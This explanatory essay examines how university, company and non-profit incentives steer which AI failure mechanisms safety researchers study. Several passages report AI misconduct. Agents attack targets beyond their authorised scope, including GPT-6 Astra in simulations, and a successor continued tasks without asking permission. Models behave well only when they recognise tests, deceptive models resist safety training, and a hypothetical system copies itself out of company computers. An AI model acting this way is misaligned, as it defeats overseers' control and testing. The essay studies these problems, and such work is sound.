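# How academic, commercial and funding incentives affect which AI failures safety researchers study

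## What AI safety researchers study and who pays them

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work now concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These models learn from large amounts of text, and developers increasingly let them act as agents that browse the web, run code and use other software. The researchers work mainly in universities, companies that build the models, and non-profit organisations funded by donations. Each kind of employer rewards some work more than other work, and some critics think these rewards have led researchers to focus on the wrong problems.

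A failure mechanism is the causal route by which an AI system does harm. The same harm can have different mechanisms. A city might lose its electricity because a hacker used an AI system to attack the grid, or because an AI system running the grid had no information that a transmission line needed maintenance and overloaded it. Both examples come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable systems.

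### The main failure mechanisms

- Misuse: a person causes harm on purpose with the system's help, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing letters from a bank.
- Unreliable behaviour on unusual inputs: the system copes with familiar cases and fails on strange ones. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the case of a driverless car that has learned to stop at red octagons and then meets a stop sign of another shape or colour.
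- A badly specified objective: the developers reward something that only approximates what they want. A chatbot whose training rewards answers that people like may learn to agree with them when they are wrong.
- A goal wrongly generalised from training: the reward was right, but a different goal would have earned just as much of it during training. An agent that has only played game levels with the exit at the right-hand edge may learn to run right, and go on running right when the exit is somewhere else.
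- Deceptive alignment: the system behaves well under training or testing because that serves a different aim. Delaney and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's cars, which produced fewer emissions in environmental tests than on the road.
- Harmful interaction between several systems: each system does roughly what its owner wants and the combination does damage. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to knock about a trillion dollars off the stock market for a short while.
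- Gradual harm to users: the damage builds up over months of ordinary use. A student who hands every essay to an assistant may lose the ability to write one, which Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, call deskilling and discuss alongside addiction.

Bad specification, wrong generalisation and deception can all produce misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

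Researchers have no agreed way to classify harms from AI. Shah and colleagues sort them by who, if anyone, intends them. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, while a mistake has no adversary. A structural risk arises when many people, organisations or systems interact, with no single one at fault. Real cases can fall into more than one group. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

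Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but focuses on the first two. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering is expected to keep severe mistakes rare, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. The second reason is a fair one for a company to give, but a government department or a law faculty might consider itself well placed to work on structural risks.

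### Why a remedy for one mechanism can do nothing for another

Suppose an AI agent refuses every request that its developer forbids. A customer asks it to test the security of the customer's own servers, which is allowed. The agent finds the servers hard to break into, notices that they run software from an outside supplier, and breaks into the supplier's systems instead. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline forbidden requests, doesn't help here, because the request was allowed and the agent went beyond it. Restricting which networks the agent could reach might have stopped it, as might a second program monitoring its actions. Shah and colleagues list both among their defences against misalignment, where they propose treating the model like an untrusted employee.

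OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes fairly close to this imaginary agent. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes simulations in which Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope, occasionally even when the instructions put everything not listed off limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the two properties separately, with one group of evaluations for how the model handles harmful requests and another for alignment, which includes staying within authorised scope.

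Fixing one AI failure can make another worse. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI withheld Astra's planned successor after tests in which the model continued tasks without asking the user's permission. The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

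Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what people want is also a better tool for people who want something terrible. They think this conflict between alignment and preventing misuse is avoidable in principle, and that other methods and good governance can ease it. But if they are right about current techniques, one cannot simply add up "safety work" as though all of it reduced the same risk.

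### Three methods that recur in the field

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters judge samples of a model's output. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the kinds of output the raters prefer more likely.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They look for patterns in those computations that correspond to concepts a person would recognise, such as "unsafe code" or "deception", and check whether strengthening or weakening a pattern changes what the model does.

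A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers have given a harmful tendency so they can study it, much as biologists study disease in mice.

These methods address different mechanisms. RLHF works on behavior that raters can see and judge, so on its own it cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when observed. Interpretability might one day tell them apart. Model organisms let researchers test whether a proposed fix works at all. Delaney and colleagues cite discouraging early experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety techniques were applied.

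### Universities, companies and non-profits

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists organisations that do AI safety work. They include university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, companies such as Anthropic and Meta, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

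*Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025) compares the sectors that do research in a neighbouring field, including what such employers reward. The field is trust and safety, the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others. The comparison is an informed sketch based on the writers' experience of working across those sectors, not on a survey, and some parts fit AI safety better than others.

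Universities reward original contributions to a discipline. Committees that decide on tenure (a permanent post) look at publications, citations and grants. Research can take anywhere from months to decades, although conference and grant deadlines come once or twice a year. Academics write mostly for other academics, and applied work is less likely to get published. They also spend a lot of time applying for funding, and the US National Science Foundation generally funds fewer than 30% of the proposals it receives. In return, universities give them relative protection to pursue controversial or risky topics.

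Companies pay for research that helps the business. Their researchers earn promotions, raises and stock by meeting targets or changing a product, usually over weeks or months, and their superiors tend to choose the questions. The researchers often work under non-disclosure agreements, and their employers discourage them from publishing findings that could damage the company's reputation or profits. Menking and colleagues note exceptions, such as corporate laboratories where staff also publish as academics do. Companies have published a lot of research on AI safety. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also note that the founders of all three companies counted reducing large-scale AI risks among their important motives, though they suspect that profit may come to matter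 more as the sums of money grow.

Non-profits depend on grants and gifts, and their researchers want to inform the public and change policy. Press coverage and further grants count as success. Funders expect several reports a year, which leaves little time for slow, deep studies. But a non-profit has no product to protect, so it can study subjects a company would rather avoid, if its mission and board allow. Donors probably have more influence in AI safety than in most technical fields. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) draw on earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues to describe a safety community that grew up mainly outside universities and whose members have overlapping sources of funding.

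People move quite freely between these settings. Menking and colleagues note this in trust and safety, and in AI generally the best-known moves are from universities to companies. Money helps explain these moves. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, about what Google spent on DeepMind. By 2024, companies produced 90% of notable AI models. A researcher who wants to study the most capable systems from the inside therefore has a strong reason to join a company, and then has to work under its targets and publication rules.

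Some distrust remains between AI companies, the AI safety community and academia. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained that much of AI companies' evidence comes from firms with a business interest in making their models look robust. Another suspected that the AI safety community was somewhat prejudiced against traditional academia because a lot of the good research had come from elsewhere.

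### The claim, and the trouble with the word "wrong"

Critics claim that rewards of these kinds lead safety researchers to neglect important failure mechanisms in favour of ones that yield papers, protect products or appeal to donors. The first part of this claim is that the rewards shape which topics get studied, by changing what people work on or who stays in the field. The second part is a judgement that the result is a distortion, meaning that effort is divided differently from how it would be if each problem got effort according to what more work on it would achieve. That judgement depends on which harms one expects and how one weighs them, and critics disagree about this.

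Some researchers want more work on AI products already in use. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 that dealt with threats to users' cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. Their explanations include commercial incentives, the pressure on academics to publish, and the appeal of problems that are easy to identify and make progress on. They say these explanations rest heavily on their own perception, so the paper offers better evidence that the gap exists than of what causes it.

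In a study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, Silva and Oduro found that safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking research on AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, which Silva and Oduro criticize. They also found that 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some of that gap was inevitable, because a language model sorted each paper into a single category and ethics was defined as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. Estimates of how much safety research there is also depend partly on how safety is defined. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who included topics such as discrimination and factual errors, put it at about 12% of papers in 2025, nearly double Silva and Oduro's figure.

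Other critics worry that systems more capable than today's might pursue aims of their own and hide them, and these critics see different gaps in the research. Delaney and colleagues found that companies published little on model organisms, interactions between several AI systems, and new designs that would be safe from the start, and had little reason to do more. They suggested that these areas might progress slowly without help from governments, donors or universities.

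*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main criticism of each field. Critics of safety research say that its attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money away from people whom AI systems are harming now. Engineers say that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. The two groups seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers in a collection of 6,442, the paper classed 83.1% of collaborations as staying within one field. The separation may be less complete than this figure suggests, because the same method classed 51% of those authors as mixed, meaning that their work used vocabulary from both fields.

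Critics find different gaps in AI companies' research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes corporate research as leaning towards alignment and pre-release testing, with less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Delaney and colleagues looked at research on safe development, which supposedly gets more of the attention, and found almost nothing on deliberately misaligned models or on systems that interact. Both criticisms can be true, but funding work on one gap would do little to fill the other.

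## How rewards and selection steer a research field

Rewards can change what a field studies by changing how researchers spend their time. They can also do so by affecting who stays in the field, even if nobody switches topic. Economists and philosophers of science have built simple models of both processes. They mostly had business, psychology and medicine in mind, but their models help show what would have to be true for rewards to pull AI safety researchers away from important problems.

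### Paying for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces an economic model of people whose jobs have more than one part, using a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers more when their pupils' test scores go up. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever isn't on the test. Standardised tests measure basic skills quite well but mostly miss other things teachers teach, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

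In a simple version, a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and benefits the employer by B(t₁, t₂). The employer can't observe the effort directly. It has only a noisy measure of the first task, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ², and it has no measure of the second task at all. It pays

wage = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. A bonus that depends on a noisy measure makes the worker's income unpredictable, and the worker dislikes this to a degree r. Together, the employer and the worker gain

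B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The best bonus makes this total as large as possible, given that the worker chooses how to divide the effort.

Workers put effort into the first task until a little more would cost them as much as the bonus is worth. They don't ignore the second task completely, even though it earns no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a teacher on a flat salary will still teach some creative thinking. If the worker does some of each task, the best bonus is

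α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome doing more of one task makes the other. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for the worker's time.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit put into the measured one. The top of the fraction is therefore what the employer gains on the measured task minus what it loses on the unmeasured one. Suppose a researcher gives up half an hour on a hard problem for every extra hour spent on papers that are easy to publish, and an hour on the hard problem is worth twice as much. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the best bonus for papers is zero, even if the employer can measure work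 on papers perfectly. If an hour on the hard problem is worth three times as much, the best bonus is negative.

However, work on one task can make another easier. A researcher's quick papers, for example, might produce tools that help with the hard problem. In that case C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus for papers than it would if the tasks were unrelated. So the argument against rewarding quick papers depends on whether the two kinds of work compete.

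The effect is most extreme when the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are split. Then any bonus for the measured task, however small, leads the worker to drop the other one entirely. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but the builder would then have no reason to spend time on helpful advice or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, the owner does best to pay a flat fee, because the builder then doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to do what the owner prefers.

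Another solution is to give measurable tasks to one person and unmeasurable ones to another, and to pay only the first by results. A permanent university post with a fixed salary is a bit like the second job, except that people usually have to publish a lot to get one.

Some business practices fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of chain-owned outlets typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of an outlet that belongs to someone else. But this evidence is about restaurants, and research differs from the model in at least two ways. Researchers often answer to several bodies at once, such as a university, a grant-maker and the reviewers at a conference, and none of them controls the whole reward. The model also assumes that the employer wants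 both tasks done. An employer that doesn't care about the second task has no reason to change the bonus when its staff neglect that task.

### How careless laboratories can take over a field

Rewards can change a field even if researchers pay no attention to them. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories whose researchers never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. One in ten of the hypotheses the laboratories test is true. In the simulation, journals always publish a positive result on a new hypothesis and never publish a negative one.

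Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous it is. Rigour takes time, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Rigour also prevents false alarms. If a laboratory detects a true effect with probability W, then its chance of "finding" an effect that doesn't exist is

W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

The laboratories start with W = 0.8 and e = 75. The formulas give the following results for a laboratory at that level and for two less careful ones, if all of them test only new hypotheses.

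| Effort (e) | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each round, one of the older laboratories closes. The simulation then picks ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most publication credit founds a new laboratory that copies its methods, with occasional small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath held W fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. They compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked giraffes had more offspring, not because any giraffe stretched its neck.

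Replication, which means repeating a study to check its result, did not stop this, even under conditions Smaldino and McElreath set to favor it. Journals published all replications, each of which earned half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned. Replications rose from 1% of studies to only about 8%, and effort still collapsed. When they forced half of all studies to be replications, effort declined more slowly but still eventually reached its minimum.

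With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average than careless ones. But a few careless laboratories were lucky and had the highest scores because nobody caught their mistakes. Since only the top laboratories started new ones, these lucky, careless laboratories were the ones that multiplied.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, covering social and behavioural science papers from 1960 to 2011. On average the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this hadn't improved over five decades of complaints from statisticians. Selection could explain this, but so could researchers who deliberately ran small studies because they were cheap. Smaldino and McElreath think the truth is probably a mixture.

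Smaldino and McElreath's model is about research methods, so it doesn't directly show that rewards change which topics people study. But the same logic could apply to topics. Selection requires that researchers differ, that the difference affects who succeeds, and that newcomers copy the successful. Topics plausibly meet these conditions, since some yield papers faster than others and students often work on their supervisor's problems. Smaldino and McElreath remark that people who want to pursue complex questions may end up without jobs if quick, shallow work produces more papers. They also note that careers rarely depend only on the number of papers. If hiring committees give enough weight to how important a candidate's topic is, the pressure could go the other way.

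### How drug companies changed a field without corrupting anyone

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that industry funding can mislead a whole field without making researchers dishonest or even unconsciously biased, which are the effects people usually worry about.

Their main example is a group of heart drugs. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, came before most heart attacks, so many doctors believed that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed this, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether the arrhythmias went away. Their method took days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

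Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should assess the drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. They withheld funding from researchers who disagreed, rather than fighting them. Even Winkle lost his contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and started testing the drugs more rigorously. The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, and later wrote textbooks and advised the FDA. Their way of measuring success gradually became standard, even among researchers who took no industry money.

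Eventually a large randomised trial tested the theory. The review article *Cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* reports that 7.7% of patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, had died after ten months, compared with 3% of those on a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that these drugs caused tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Morganroth held the same views before he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. So they could honestly say that the money hadn't changed their minds. The companies had chosen them for what they already believed.

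Holman and Bruner then tested this explanation in a simulation of 20 researchers studying a slightly harmful drug, which lowers patients' chance of doing well from 50% to 45%. The researchers are honest and update their beliefs rationally, using their own data and their colleagues'. But each measures success slightly differently, which makes the drug look better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a certain margin. The extra experiments give these researchers more influence over their colleagues' beliefs. Newcomers also become more likely to adopt these researchers' methods, because newcomers tend to learn from the most productive people.

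The more money the company gave out, the less often the researchers reached the right answer. If all the researchers used the same method, the money made no difference, because the company had nobody to favour. When methods varied enough, the simulated researchers often settled on the worse treatment even without industry funding.

Holman and Bruner also added to their model an independent funder that supported the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. The independent funder helped only if it ignored industry-funded work when it judged applicants.

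Cardiologists could eventually run a trial that counted deaths, but nobody can run a comparable trial to find out whether today's AI safety methods will work on much more capable future systems. If AI companies favoured researchers with convenient but mistaken views about such systems, the mistake could take longer to discover than it did in the drug case.

### An example with a hundred researchers

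The same kind of selection could affect the choice of topic. Suppose 50 researchers start work on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one. Each year, everyone who gets a result carries on, and so do half of those who don't.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a result each year | 60% | 5% |
| Value of a result | 1 | 20 |
| Expected value per researcher per year | 0.6 | 1.0 |
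| Chance of carrying on each year | 80% | 52.5% |
| Researchers at the start | 50 | 50 |
| After one year | 40 | 26 |
| After two years | 32 | 14 |
| After three years | 26 | 7 |

The chance of carrying on is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for the easy problem and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 for the hard one. After three years, nearly four-fifths of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem, although each person on the hard problem was expected to produce more value. If newcomers replaced everyone who left and chose problems in proportion to the number of people already working on each, about 22 of the 100 researchers would be working on the hard problem after three years and only one or two after ten.

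The value of a result doesn't affect who stays. The hard problem is the better choice only if solving it is worth more than 12. If it were worth 5 instead of 20, its expected value would be only 0.25 per researcher per year, and the field would be better off with fewer people working on it. But the same numbers of researchers would remain, 26 and 7. So we can't tell whether a field is distorted just by counting how many people work on each problem, or even by showing that selection caused the imbalance.

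The disadvantage of working on the hard problem also depends on how often researchers are reviewed. With yearly reviews, about 16 people would still be working on the easy problem after five years and 2 on the hard one. With a single review at the end of the five years, about 50 and 31 would remain, which is a much smaller disadvantage.

### Wentworth's account of alignment research

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most AI safety researchers work on problems that are easier to study rather than those that most need solving. He compared them to the drunk man in the joke behind the term "streetlight effect", who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

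His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who join a training programme or get a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it really knows, even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge find the truth. He soon has some small results, and both he and his funders think he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders can easily see whether Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to tell whether his work makes human extinction less likely.

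Wentworth also imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build human-level AI but needs a safety strategy. This leader consults two experts. One thinks safety is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other has a theory that, read generously, might sometimes justify racing. The company adopts the second theory. As in the heart-drug case, the company doesn't need to change any expert's mind, because it can choose the expert whose views suit it. But Wentworth adds that the version of the theory that spreads through the company supports racing even more than the expert's own version does, a change that choosing between experts doesn't explain.

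Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because even newcomers tend to drift towards easy problems, which he calls "flinching away". Another imaginary researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, has no idea where to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she might justify this by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, according to Wentworth, people like Carol just don't think about it, because their friends treat their work as useful.

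This part of the argument is difficult to test because someone who deliberately starts with a simpler version of a problem, for good reasons, would say much the same things as Carol. Wentworth mentions a workshop on the puzzle game *Baba Is You* where people apparently made the same sort of simplifying assumptions very reliably, but an anecdote about a game is weak evidence about how researchers work.

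Wentworth assumes the streetlight effect and doesn't measure it. He says he isn't trying to convince people who disagree, and he links to other essays for the arguments that current research avoids the hard problems. He gives no figures for how many newcomers start on the hard problems or how many give up. He also acknowledges that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

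A critic who replied beneath Wentworth's essay thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability, meaning that researchers choose problems where more work is likely to achieve something. The critic accepts that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy, but thinks most of the essay is a matter of taste, since Wentworth prefers an approach closer to physics than most alignment researchers do. The critic also repeats another commenter Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. If so, it may be unfair to expect alignment research to be different.

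In the example with a hundred researchers, tractability is the chance of getting a result, and it has to be weighed against the result's value. A 5% chance at something worth 20 is better than a 60% chance at something worth 1. Wentworth and his critic could therefore agree about how selection works but disagree about whether it does harm, because they would put different numbers in the table.

Wentworth's story also gives only limited support for keeping people on hard problems, because if Alice really had no chance of making progress, she was right to leave. Wentworth worries that too few people who could make progress are taking her place. He blames this mainly on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc, and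 to let them form a mostly separate community so that the existing one doesn't pull them back towards easier work.

Wentworth's case for this depends on who is joining the field now. He describes the students in these clubs as fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities, and thinks they generally lack the skills to start on the hardest problems. The critic replies that he is wrong about the technical backgrounds of people at MATS, one of the training programmes in his story about Alice and Bob. Neither gives figures, though the programme's admissions records could presumably help settle the question.

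## Publication incentives in universities

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and a doctoral student usually needs several accepted papers to get a university job. A student who wants to work on AI safety might choose between three projects. The first would develop a method for making chatbots refuse more harmful requests, which would reduce misuse. The second would study whether people lose skills when they use a chatbot every day. The third would try to find out whether very capable models behave better when they detect that someone is testing them, which could be a sign of deceptive alignment.

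### From an idea to an accepted paper

A student's next submission deadline is probably less than a year away. The student can test a refusal method in a few days by giving a model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Measuring lost skills takes much longer because the student has to recruit people and follow them. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who want more research on deskilling and addiction, cite a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users and a four-month study of essay writers. They point out that a harmful answer is usually visible in a single message, while dependence on a chatbot may only show up over many conversations.

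The student also needs a model. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, and a university can run the smaller models cheaply. These are adequate for developing a refusal method, but a small model may not be capable enough to recognise when it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's examination of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the pattern in the model's internal computations that went with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

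A student who could only send the model messages couldn't have done this. The student could instead build a model organism from a small downloadable model, but would then have to argue that the results apply to larger models.

The student then has to convince reviewers that the project worked. This is easiest with a benchmark, a standard test that lets researchers compare methods by their scores. Researchers studying toxic language built datasets and benchmarks early, so a student can score a new method straight away. Someone studying deskilling might have to invent a measure and persuade reviewers that it is sound. Missing data can also hold back work on misuse. Chalkidis and Søgaard think it prevents academics from doing some research on malicious users and inappropriate content.

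Finally, the project might fail. If the refusal method doesn't work, the student can adjust it and try again before the deadline, but a four-month study that finds no change in people's skills leaves no time to start again, and reviewers may find that result less interesting than an alarming one. The student could therefore sensibly choose the refusal project even if work on deskilling or deception would do more good.

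### Which harms the papers cover

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched by keyword for safety papers published from 2022 to 2025 at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and at the main language technology conferences. The number of safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025. Much of this increase came from the conferences growing. Safety's share of all papers rose only from about 9% to about 12%, and if it had stayed at 9%, there would still have been about 1,600 safety papers in 2025.

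The most common topics were false information, and discrimination and hate speech. Far fewer papers dealt with malicious use or inappropriate content, such as violent or sexual material. Harms to users' cognition and mental health were studied least, with only 10 papers in 2025. Over all four years, two papers covered addiction and none covered deskilling.

A review of the technical reports, system cards and blog posts that companies publish about their models covered seven model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Companies wrote about discrimination and hate speech from the start, and had long considered inappropriate content and malicious use. Cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats got more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction got very little. The review counted a topic if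 the company discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to reduce it, so it may include problems that companies mentioned but did not fix.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for these priorities:

- Regulation: companies have to deal with harms that the law covers, such as discrimination.
- Commercial incentives: companies want products that people find useful, trust and feel comfortable with.
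- Tangibility: some harms are easy to identify in a model's output.
- Easy progress: researchers prefer problems on which they expect results, partly because academics must publish.
- Capture: companies have most of the money, computers and talent, so academics end up examining or improving what companies build.

These explanations are largely the researchers' own impressions, and their paper counts fit some better than others. False information is one of the two most popular topics, even though they say it is often hard to identify because checking a disputed claim takes a lot of work. Inappropriate content is easy to identify but has far fewer papers, so tangibility doesn't explain the ranking very well. The researchers' suggestion that companies want users to trust their products fits the interest in false information better.

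Chalkidis and Søgaard found that false information was the dominant safety topic at FAccT too, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critical research about AI and its effects on people. The reviewers' preference for benchmarks therefore can't fully explain the topic's dominance either.

Keyword counts can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked by hand whether each keyword in the company documents had the relevant meaning, but there were too many conference papers to do the same. They list only three search terms for deskilling: "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". A paper about students who learn less when a chatbot helps them might use none of these. The safety count may also be too high, because "risk" was one of its keywords and has a technical meaning in machine learning. Chalkidis and Søgaard say they were looking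 for general trends, not exact numbers. Even if they missed nine out of ten papers on deskilling, there would have been only about 100 in 2025.

The search had no category for misaligned AI, so its results can't show whether conferences neglect deceptive alignment. The results also can't separate universities from companies, because both publish at these conferences.

Some researchers outside these conferences do study deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a medical study that found doctors became worse at colonoscopies after regularly using AI assistance. They also cite a survey about AI and critical thinking, which covered more than 300 office workers and other professionals and appeared at a human-computer interaction conference. But few people who study deskilling seem to be AI researchers who know how to change a model's behaviour.

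### Defences against an attack with no clear use

Researchers can be drawn to a threat because results on it are easy to score, even if it has little to do with real attacks. This happened with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a model misclassify it. Other researchers proposed many defences and often presented them as contributions to security.

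Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers used essentially the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture x with the correct label y, and can add a change δ to its pixels as long as the change is smaller than some limit ε. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

where L measures how wrong the model is and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers then score a defence by how often the model still gets x + δ wrong.

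Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues had helped to establish small-perturbation adversarial examples as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", a 2018 critique by Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and three others, reported that this hadn't happened. The best defences mostly worked by optimising the score directly, and didn't seem to help against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues took the number of papers on the problem as a sign that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. This is a plausible inference, but they didn't ask researchers why they had chosen the topic.

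Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker would need to fool with changes people can't see, and couldn't find a convincing example. Papers often imagined an attacker subtly altering a stop sign to fool a driverless car, but knocking the sign over or putting a bag on it is much easier. Someone avoiding a traffic camera can spray their number plate so that it comes out overexposed in photographs. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can obviously crop the picture to avoid detection because viewers won't mind.

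The best available defence for pictures of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it under the usual rules, but it failed every time researchers altered only the background and left the digits readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also defeated it, typically after about six tries. Many other defences made models worse at classifying ordinary pictures, so an attacker could submit unaltered pictures until the model got one wrong.

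Even the score was unreliable, because finding the most damaging change is computationally very hard. Researchers used approximate searches instead, and a poor search makes a defence look stronger than it is. Three later papers showed that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Academic criticism did expose these errors, but the papers mostly corrected the scores and left the rules unchanged.

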